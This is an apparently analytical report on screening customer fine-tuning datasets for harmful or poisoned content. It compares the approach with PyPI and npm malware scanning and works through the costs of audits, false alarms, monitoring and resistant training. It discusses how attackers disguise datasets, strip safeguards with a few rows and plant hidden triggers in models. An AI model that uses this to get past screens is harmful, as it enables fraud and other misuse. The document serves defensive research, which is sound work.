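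The team testing the screen should know how it works. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence, following the standard principle that a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. A second team that sees only what a customer sees would show how much protection secrecy adds. Both teams should include people as well as automated tools. On the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. More than 500 people took part in that contest, more than most providers could recruit, but automated testing like that being developed by Balcells Obeso and colleagues could partly compensate for having fewer people.

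An attack should count as a success only if the file passes and the trained model then does harm. Disguising a dataset may weaken its effect, and a screen that leaves attackers with data that barely works is still useful, even if its detection rate is low. Clarke and colleagues found that clean rows can strengthen the effect of bad ones, so the team also has to submit complete files.

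## How do package registries screen uploads, and what do they catch?

Package registries are public libraries of reusable code, and they have screened files from strangers for years. Anyone can download the files and look for what the registry missed, so we know much more about registries' failures than about those of fine-tuning providers. Registries remove a lot of malware, but in the worst recent attacks, outsiders spotted the malware after it was available to download.

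### What a malicious package does

npm, which belongs to GitHub, is the main registry for JavaScript, and the Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main one for Python. A programmer who needs code for, say, reading dates types one command, which downloads a suitable package and any other packages it depends on. Anyone can open an account and publish, and nobody has to approve the code first. That is how volunteers come to maintain code that large companies rely on.

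A package can run its own commands during installation, which some legitimate packages need for setup. A malicious package typically uses them to search the computer for passwords and access tokens and send them to the attacker. This can happen even if the programmer never uses the package. Version 12 of npm's installation tool turned these commands off by default in July 2026, according to Trent's *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (2026). But malware can also start in other ways. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a credential stealer that ran every time Python started.

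Most malware on PyPI arrives in new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. Attackers do more damage when they steal a maintainer's credentials and add malware to a package that people already use.

### One upload, from publication to quarantine

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the times for two attacks of this second kind. The attackers had obtained an access token and used it to publish malicious releases of LiteLLM, a library for calling language models. They did the same to Telnyx, another popular package. The releases were available as soon as they were uploaded:

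| | LiteLLM | Telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Upload to first report | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| First report to quarantine | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Total exposure | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

People downloaded the malicious LiteLLM releases more than 119,000 times in those two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically fetch the newest version, so the attackers could reach many users without persuading them to upgrade.

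PyPI relies heavily on outsiders to find malware. Any logged-in user can report a project through a web form, and trusted security researchers can send reports directly from their scanners. Thirteen users reported LiteLLM. Reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine of Telnyx, but it took longer than the LiteLLM quarantine. Automation may save little time if the system has to wait for a second report. An early proposal in PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) would have required two reports, at least one from a trusted researcher.

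Nobody can install a quarantined project, and its owner can't change it, but an administrator can restore it. Before PyPI introduced quarantine in August 2024, administrators could only delete a project, which was practically irreversible. By the end of that year they had quarantined about 140 projects, restoring one and deleting the rest. The restored project contained disguised code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed the problem when asked. One reversal in about 140 is a very good record, but administrators had chosen these projects after reading reports about them, so an automatic scanner probably wouldn't do as well.

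According to PyPI (2025), administrators handled 66% of the year's 2,000 or more malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest cases took four days. In 2023, most reports took up to about eight hours. These times are counted from the report, but users are at risk from the moment of upload. In the LiteLLM case, slightly more than half of the exposure period had passed before anyone reported the malware.

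The workload is growing quickly. People created about 130,000 projects on PyPI in 2025, roughly 360 a day, and by spring 2026 they were creating 700 to 800 a day. Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026) quotes the Python security developer Seth Larson as saying that the amount of malware published to and removed from PyPI rose 60% in a year.

### npm's scan before release

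npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day, hundreds of them malicious. In April 2026, GitHub wrote that it scanned every version and that a person confirmed each detection before the company acted. It explained that even a 1% false-alarm rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases every day.

In July, GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) announced that npm would now scan packages before anyone could install them. npm then releases the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it, usually after about five minutes. Publishers may be able to appeal a block.

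Some legitimate packages, such as tools for testing a company's defences, look like malware to a scanner. npm now asks their maintainers to declare this and include a file explaining what the code is for. The declaration doesn't guarantee publication, and later versions can't drop it. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* objects that no attacker will make such a declaration, so only honest maintainers will do the extra work. That's true, but the explanation can still help a reviewer clear a legitimate package.

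OpenSourceMalware also argues that five minutes is too short for human review or meaningful dynamic analysis. It's only partly right about human review, because npm can release most packages quickly and hold the doubtful ones for longer. It seems too pessimistic about dynamic analysis. Küchler and colleagues found that Windows programs run little new code after their first two minutes in a sandbox, though packages may behave differently. Running 30,000 packages a day for two minutes each would take only about 42 sandboxes. GitHub hasn't described its scanner, so it's unknown whether it does anything like this, and it hasn't published a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

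### How accurate the scanners are

In *Bad Snakes*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2023) interviewed PyPI's administrators about what they needed from a scanner, then tested several existing tools, including PyPI's own malware checks. The administrators considered even a 0.01% false-alarm rate too high, but the tools' rates ranged from 15% to 97%. Some tools raised alerts more often on harmless packages than on malicious ones.

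The tools raised false alarms partly because many of their rules looked for behaviour that is suspicious in an installation script but normal elsewhere. When the tools scanned only those scripts, the median harmless package set off three alerts or fewer. When they scanned all the Python files, the median rose to between 10 and 85, depending on the tool, and one harmless package set off 145,799, the most of any, according to a summary by the security company Chainguard. Stricter thresholds removed many of these alerts but also made the tools miss much of the malware.

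Newman told Dark Reading that a useful scanner would need a false-alarm rate of around 0.01%, even if it missed some malware as a result. PyPI had about 20,000 releases a week at the time, so a 1% rate would have meant 200 unnecessary investigations, compared with two at 0.01%.

A newer detector came much closer to Newman's target for false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) tested it on all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over 39 days. The detector flagged 144, and human reviewers confirmed 113 of them as malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were users' test projects and six were pranks, such as a package that displays "Crazy Thursday" messages. If the packages it passed were nearly all harmless, the false-alarm rate was about 0.05%. That is five times Newman's target, but it meant fewer than four flags a day, which one person could probably review. The reviewers checked only the flagged packages,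 so the test doesn't show what share of the malicious packages the detector caught.

Other projects also run the packages. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, Duan and colleagues (2021) combined static and dynamic analysis with checks on metadata, such as a package's name and author. They searched npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for Ruby) and reported 339 packages as malicious. The registries confirmed 278 of these (82%), including three with more than 100,000 downloads each.

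The Open Source Security Foundation's Package Analysis project, which started in 2022, runs packages in a sandbox and records which files they open, which commands they run and which addresses they contact. Its first results included more than 200 malicious packages. Most only sent a few details about the computer back to the package's author, and researchers probably wrote them in the hope of a reward for finding a weakness. Like some of the disputed fine-tuning jobs in the study by Egler and colleagues, these packages behaved maliciously, but the people who made them may not have intended harm.

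### What screening missed

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by using stolen maintainer accounts to add a malicious installation script to popular packages. When someone installed one, the script stole that person's credentials, which could include those needed to publish further packages. GitHub writes in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it "was notified" of the attack on 14 September, so the first warning evidently came from outside the company. GitHub then removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads containing known traces of the worm.

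A second wave followed in November. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found it among the alerts from the company's scanner and at first assumed it was a false alarm.

The ChainDrop attack, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, began on 4 August 2026. Attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads, and published a release through the project's normal process. The malicious version therefore carried a valid signed record of its origin (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). Such a record shows where a package was built but doesn't prove that its code is harmless.

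Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* describes how Elastic, an outside company, noticed the attack when a tool it had built to watch npm for malicious packages sent its team an alert. Microsoft counted more than 400 affected packages, while Aikido counted at least 868, according to CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages*.

GitHub had announced the pre-release scan a week earlier but hadn't given a start date, so we can't tell whether it was running when ChainDrop struck. It was running in September, when someone uploaded four npm packages containing exactly the same malicious file as an attack in May, and all four passed. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Aikido found them. The file's fingerprint had been public for months. Even OpenSourceMalware, which doubted that the scan would stop sophisticated attacks, had predicted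 that it would catch exact copies of this worm.

Slower campaigns can also succeed. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes one that has published just eight malicious npm packages since August 2023.

These cases don't give a detection rate, because packages that npm blocks rarely make the news. But they suggest two precautions for fine-tuning. A provider should regularly rerun its screen on datasets it has already refused, to check that it still catches them. It should also be careful about relaxing its checks for long-standing customers, because someone may have stolen a customer's account or tampered with data the customer collected in good faith.

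### Reviewers set the limit

Registry administrators asked for an extremely low false-alarm rate because they had so few people to investigate alerts. At the end of 2024, PyPI had one full-time security employee and volunteer help, and the Python Developer Tooling Handbook still describes a one-person safety team in 2026. A registry with ten times the staff could run the same scanner at a lower threshold and catch more malware.

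A fine-tuning provider can set its threshold the same way, based on how many flagged jobs its reviewers can examine properly in a day. It should leave some room for surges, since a team sized for PyPI's average day would have fallen behind during two malware campaigns in the first half of 2024. PyPI received about 1,400 reports through its new system in that period, and each campaign accounted for roughly 500 of them.

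Fine-tuning providers may be able to tolerate more false alarms per upload than a registry can. A job costs the customer money and takes time to train, so a provider probably receives far fewer jobs than npm receives packages. But each review could take longer, since the reviewer may have to read thousands of rows and prompt a model.

### Holding a job instead of refusing it

Because quarantine is reversible, PyPI can act on weaker evidence than it would need to delete a package. A fine-tuning provider could similarly train the model but withhold it while someone investigates. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer gets the model a day late but doesn't have to change the data, resubmit the job or open a new account.

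Quarantine should work even better for fine-tuning than for packages. PyPI usually quarantines a package after people have started installing it, while a provider can hold a model before anyone uses it. A mistaken quarantine also affects fewer people. Wrongly quarantining a popular package may stop thousands of programmers from installing it, but holding a model delays only one customer and that customer's users.

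Refusing an obviously harmful file straight away saves the cost of training. Quarantine makes most sense for files that look odd but may be legitimate, like the moderators' collection of abusive posts. An explanation from the customer could help here, as it does at npm. If the customer says the model is supposed to output labels, the reviewer can check that it does. The explanation shouldn't exempt the job from any test, since a forum moderator and an attacker could write the same one.

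Someone also has to decide what to do with each upload that is held. If privacy commitments prevent employees from reading the customer's data, they may have to ask permission first or rely on tests of the model.

### Nobody else can look

Package users can also delay installing new releases so that outsiders have time to detect malicious ones. For this reason, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages automatically, now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. PyPI likewise recommends that programmers set their tools to ignore very new packages. A three-day wait would have avoided both the LiteLLM and Telnyx releases, which PyPI quarantined within hours.

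The same delay would do little for a fine-tuned model. During those three days, companies like Elastic and Aikido examine new packages, partly because their own customers install them. No outside company can examine a private dataset or a model that only one customer can use. A delay would help only if the provider itself used the time, for example to run more tests.

Users of fine-tuned models are also less help than users of packages. The people who installed LiteLLM were the attack's victims and had good reason to report it. If an attacker has trained a model to help with fraud, the attacker is its user, and the people being defrauded probably don't know the model exists. A careless customer like the tutoring company might report a problem, but only after a pupil has come across it.

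This makes a provider's mistakes harder to discover as well as to correct. Anyone could download the four npm packages, so Aikido could show that npm's scan had missed a known worm. If a provider accepts an exact copy of a dataset it previously refused, probably nobody will tell the provider. Few complaints about harmful models could mean that the screen works well or that no one is in a position to complain.

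Providers could get some of the benefit of outside scrutiny without publishing customers' files. Many customers train on public datasets, which researchers can scan as they scan packages. GitHub keeps a public database of malicious and vulnerable packages, and any provider could check incoming files against a similar public list of tampered datasets. Providers could also share fingerprints of datasets they have confirmed as harmful, or give independent testers confidential access to their screening systems.

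None of this would show how often a screen flags ordinary customers. *MalGuard* could measure the equivalent rate for packages, using every package uploaded in a 39-day period, because the packages were public. Only the provider has a comparable collection of real fine-tuning jobs, so the provider would have to measure the rate and publish it.

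## What does screening cost, and how many false alarms can a provider afford?

An audit of a fine-tuning job cost about $1 in 2025. A more thorough one would probably cost less than $15 today. That is little compared with the cost of training a large model, but more than the cost of training some small ones. False alarms can cost as much as the audits. When harmful jobs are rare, most flagged jobs come from honest customers, and the provider has to pay people to review those jobs and may lose some of the customers' business.

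### The price of an audit

The cheapest useful audit that Egler and colleagues priced cost about $1 and took an agent about 24 turns over several minutes. The agent could read single rows and question both models. Their average fine-tuning job cost $120, so the audit added less than 1% to the cost.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* give the prices of that model and of possible replacements, per million tokens read and written. Each model charges five times as much for writing as for reading, so the cost of an audit with the same number of tokens changes in proportion:

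| Auditor | Reading / writing | Same audit (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3 / $15 | $1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $0.67 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $1.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2.67 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $2.67 |

A newer model may generate longer reasoning, which would raise the cost. But an agent rereads its earlier turns at every step, and text the model has already processed costs only $0.20 per million tokens with Fable 5.2.

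The settings that caught more also cost more. Egler and colleagues don't give a price for the setting that caught 56.2% of harmful jobs, but a rough estimate is possible. If each of the 330 test requests has 100 tokens and each reply has 300, the replies cost about $1.30 at OpenAI's prices for a tuned GPT-4.1. A judge and an auditor at $2 per million tokens bring the total to about $2. The agent ran this test three times in one published audit, which would add about $6.

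Having a cheap model summarise the whole file costs much less. A file of 1,000 rows with 400 tokens each has 400,000 tokens, which cost $0.40 as input to Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic halves the price for requests that can wait, which suits this task because the chunks don't depend on one another.

| Audit | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | Cost per job (estimate, except the first) |
|---|---|---|
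| Data and questioning | 20.3% | $1 |
| The same, with a summary of the file | 43.7% | $1.40 |
| Ten audits and a final auditor | 50.7% | at least $10, probably $11 or more |
| All tools | 56.2% | about $7 |

The summary looks like the best buy by a wide margin. The measured rates are noisy, but the tenfold price of pooling is certain.

### When the audit costs more than the training

The $120 average is a poor guide to small jobs. Providers usually charge for training by the token, and Together AI's *Pricing* explains that the bill covers every token processed, so three passes through a file cost three times as much as one. Three passes through the 400,000-token file come to 1.2 million tokens. For open-weight models, the table uses the rates for LoRA training on the hosting service Fireworks, as listed in Morph's *Fireworks AI Pricing* (2026):

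| Model | Price per million tokens | Price of the job | A $1 audit as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $25 | $30 | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $5 | $6 | 17% |
| Open, over 300 billion parameters | $10 | $12 | 8% |
| Open, 16 to 80 billion | $3 | $3.60 | 28% |
| Open, up to 16 billion | $0.50 | $0.60 | 167% |

CostBench's *All Together AI Fine-tuning Plans & Pricing* lists almost the same rate, $0.48, for Together's smallest models. The two GPT-4.1 rows will soon be out of date because OpenAI is retiring both models on January 14, 2027.

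Ten rows were enough to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and five passes through ten such rows would cost about a cent on the smallest open models. That would not cover a $1 audit. A provider could charge a minimum fee or audit small models less thoroughly. Less thorough audits are defensible for small open-weight models, which an attacker could train at home anyway. For the largest models, which can do the most harm, even the $7 audit is affordable.

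Reinforcement fine-tuning leaves more room in the budget for screening. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the reinforcement fine tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for o4-mini, so a $1 audit costs as much as 36 seconds of training.

### Paying for training that nobody can use

Sandbox testing needs the finished model, so Microsoft, which doesn't charge when a model fails its safety test, absorbs the cost of training it.

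The provider loses money only on the jobs it refuses, because customers whose models pass pay for their own training. If it refuses 128 of 10,000 jobs at $120 each, it gives up about $15,400 in revenue, or $1.54 per job submitted. Its actual loss is lower because the price includes a profit. If most of the refused jobs are harmless, most of that money is spent training harmless models that nobody gets to use.

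### Fifty harmful jobs in ten thousand

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, of which 50 are harmful, and its screen has a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches about 28 harmful jobs, misses 22, and flags about 100 honest customers. Only 22% of its flags are right. With base rate $b$, detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of correct flags is

$$\frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

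The same screen looks very different at other base rates:

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 281 | 219 | 95 | 75% |
| 50 | 28 | 22 | 100 | 22% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 100 | under 3% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for software that watches computer networks for break-ins, because harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. His argument holds here too. If the screen caught all 50 harmful jobs, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 22% to only 33%. If it still caught 56.2% but raised half as many false alarms, the share would rise to 36%.

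For half of the flagged jobs to be harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.28% if there were 50 harmful jobs, and to 0.028% if there were five. Nobody has shown that an auditing agent can achieve either rate. The 1% rate comes from 100 audits of harmless jobs, which are too few to measure rates that low.

No provider discussed here has published its base rate of harmful jobs, and a provider can't read it from its own records because it doesn't know which harmful jobs it missed. It could estimate the total by dividing the number of confirmed harmful jobs by the detection rate, but the result depends heavily on that rate. With 28 confirmed jobs, a detection rate of 56.2% gives a total of about 50. If real attackers have adapted and the true rate is 10%, the total would be 280.

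### Reviewers and lost customers

Someone has to review the 128 flagged jobs. If each review takes an hour at $75 an hour, the reviews cost about $9,600, or roughly $1 per job submitted.

Reviewers' capacity also limits the acceptable false-alarm rate, as it does at package registries. A team that can clear 12 false alarms a day can handle a 1% rate if the service receives 1,200 jobs a day, but only a 0.1% rate if it receives 12,000.

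The automated part of the audit takes only minutes, and ten audits can run at once. OpenAI gives 30% off requests that can wait up to two hours, but an agent's turns must run one after another, so 24 turns could take up to two days. A human review could easily add a day, and most of the customers it delayed would be honest.

Some wrongly flagged customers will leave. On Microsoft's blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that "hundreds of customers" had run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of these two models. That is an average of more than two billion tokens per customer, although a few large customers may account for most of the total. At the $3 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for input to a tuned GPT-4.1, two billion tokens cost $6,000, or 50 times the price of the average training job. If one in ten wrongly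 flagged customers leaves and takes $6,000 of business elsewhere, each false alarm costs $600 in lost sales on average.

These assumptions are crude, but they show which costs matter. For 10,000 jobs:

| Cost | 50 harmful jobs | 5 harmful jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Audits with all tools, at $7 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Reviews, at $75 per flag | $9,600 | $7,700 |
| Lost sales, at $600 per false alarm | $59,700 | $60,000 |
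| Unpaid training of harmful jobs, at $120 | $3,400 | $300 |
| Total | about $143,000 | about $138,000 |
| Per harmful job stopped | about $5,100 | about $49,000 |

(The last cost assumes that reviewers clear every honest customer, who then pays for the model.)

Screening costs about $14 per job in total, or 12% of the average price of training. Whether it is worth that much depends on how much harm a stopped job would have done. If the average harm is $20,000, screening prevents more harm than it costs at the higher base rate but not at the lower one. Because most of that harm would fall on other people, such as fraud victims, while the provider bears the whole cost of screening, a provider that considers only its own finances will screen too little.

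### Two checks together

Take two checks that each have a 50% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and suppose that their errors are independent. If the provider flags a job when either check does, the detection rate is $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$ and the false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.99^2$, or about 2%. If it requires both, the rates are $0.5^2 = 25\%$ and $0.01^2 = 0.01\%$. With 50 harmful jobs in 10,000:

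| Rule | Harmful jobs caught | Honest customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 25 | 100 | 20% |
| Either check | 37 or 38 | 198 | 16% |
| Both checks | 12 or 13 | 1 | 93% |

A provider can use both rules at once, for example by refusing jobs that both checks flag and holding for review those that only one flags. It would then refuse about one honest customer in 10,000 outright, but its staff would have about 220 jobs to review.

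Real checks won't be independent, and their false alarms can overlap just as their misses can. For example, a security company may have good reasons to include malware in its training file. The file could set off a data check, and the resulting model could set off a sandbox test by answering questions about malware. If 30% of the harmless jobs flagged by the first check also set off the second, requiring both checks to flag a job gives a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, instead of the 0.01% expected if the checks were independent.

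### A cheap check first

Most of the screening money goes on jobs that are obviously fine, so a provider could run a cheap check on every job and an expensive one only on the jobs the cheap check flags. The cheap check can have a high false-alarm rate, because a false alarm means paying for the second check rather than losing a customer.

Suppose the first check costs $0.50 and catches 80% of harmful jobs with a 10% false-alarm rate. These figures are invented, since nobody has published a rate for this use. Out of 10,000 jobs, the first check flags 40 harmful and 995 harmless ones for the second check. The second check is the pooled audit, which costs $11 and has a measured detection rate of 50.7% and a measured false-alarm rate of 1%.

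| | Pooled audit on every job | Cheap check first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $110,000 | about $16,400 |
| Harmful jobs caught | 25 | 20 (if errors are independent) |
| Honest customers flagged | 100 | 10 (if errors are independent) |

The saving is about 85%. Auditing every job in full would catch about five more harmful jobs, at over $18,000 each.

Without the assumption of independence, the two-stage screen could catch 15 to 25 harmful jobs and flag as many as 100 honest customers. It catches the most harmful jobs if the cheap check misses only those that the pooled audit would also miss.

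If an attacker's job passes the cheap check, the provider never runs the expensive one on it. Auditing a random 2% of the jobs that pass would cost about $2,000 more and give the provider some idea of what the cheap check misses. But if it missed ten harmful jobs, the sample would have only an 18% chance of including any of them, so the provider would have to collect results for many months.

### Identity checks and monitoring

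Identity checks make it harder for an attacker to return with a new account. If verification costs $5 per customer and each customer submits ten jobs, it adds $0.50 per job. If it also deters half of the attackers in the example above, the screen misses 11 harmful jobs instead of 22. The screen still flags about 100 honest customers, so the share of correct flags drops from 22% to 12% even though the service is safer.

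OpenAI already labels its specialised models for cybersecurity and life sciences "Trusted Access" in its price list, which suggests that only approved customers can use them. Restricting access this way would offer little protection against a careless customer or a stolen account.

Unlike tests before release, monitoring after release doesn't require the provider to guess the trigger, because the attacker has to send the real one to the model. But the cost grows with use. Reading two billion tokens with a model priced at $2 per million would cost $4,000, far more than any audit above. Reading a random 1% would cost $40 but miss most isolated incidents. Probes on the model's hidden states should be cheaper, because the model computes those states anyway. Monitoring also comes too late to prevent the first harmful reply.

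### Training that resists harmful rows

A provider could also accept a doubtful file and limit what the model learns from it. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages.

The first takes place once, before any customer arrives. The provider trains the base model to refuse harmful requests while also keeping this quantity small:

$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

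$L_{\text{harm}}$ measures how improbable a set of harmful answers is under the model. The formula compares its value at the current weights $\theta$ with its value at $\phi$, the weights within a distance $\rho$ of $\theta$ that make those answers most probable. If the difference is small, no weight change within that distance can make the model much more likely to give the harmful answers, so harmful rows have little effect at first.

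The second stage takes place during the customer's training. For each row, the method compares the probability of the customer's reply $a_i$ to the prompt $u_i$ with the probability of a stock refusal, then turns the result into a weight:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(a_i \mid u_i)}{p(\text{refusal} \mid u_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

The sum covers the rows in the current batch. In a batch of two, a harmless row with $r = 2$ gets 99.3% of the weight and a harmful row with $r = -3$ gets 0.7%. The model's existing safety training thus determines which rows get little weight.

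Nguyen and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with four tasks, mixing 20% harmful rows into each dataset. They compared it with Lisa, which alternates between the customer's rows and safety examples, and Booster, which prepares the base model in advance:

| Method | Harmful replies | Task score | Hours per job | One-off hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 33.57% | 62.61 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
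| Lisa | 15.29% | 60.97 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Booster | 19.04% | 65.20 | 0.26 | 5.09 |
| Antibody | 7.04% | 63.51 | 0.46 | 5.81 |

Antibody did worse on one task than its average suggests. After 100 epochs of training on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, 24.18% of replies were still harmful with Antibody, compared with 11.44% with Lisa. Combining Booster with Lisa worked nearly as well as Antibody on the other three tasks (1.84% against 1.32%), and did better on a Gemma model. Since neither Booster nor Lisa adds to the hours per job in the table, the combination may be the better choice.

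Antibody made each job take 77% longer. Fireworks AI rents training hardware from $8 per GPU-hour, so the extra 0.20 hours cost $1.60, about as much as a simple audit. But the overhead grows with the size of the job, while the cost of an audit mostly doesn't. If a $120 job also became 77% more expensive, the extra $92 would pay for 13 audits with all tools.

Resistant training rejects no customers, so it avoids the usual kind of false alarm, but it could still harm an honest customer without anyone noticing. If the base model is more likely to refuse than to label an abusive post, training would give the forum moderators' rows little weight, and the moderators would receive a poorly trained classifier with no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues measured usefulness on film reviews, news, school mathematics and general instructions, none of which closely resembles that case.

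The harmful rows in these tests openly answered harmful requests, and a moderation classifier has a fair chance of catching such rows at very little cost. The weights depend on the model's tendency to refuse, so they probably give little protection against obedience training, where no single row contains a harmful request. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters. For now, resistant training makes most sense as protection against the few openly harmful rows that get through a filter.
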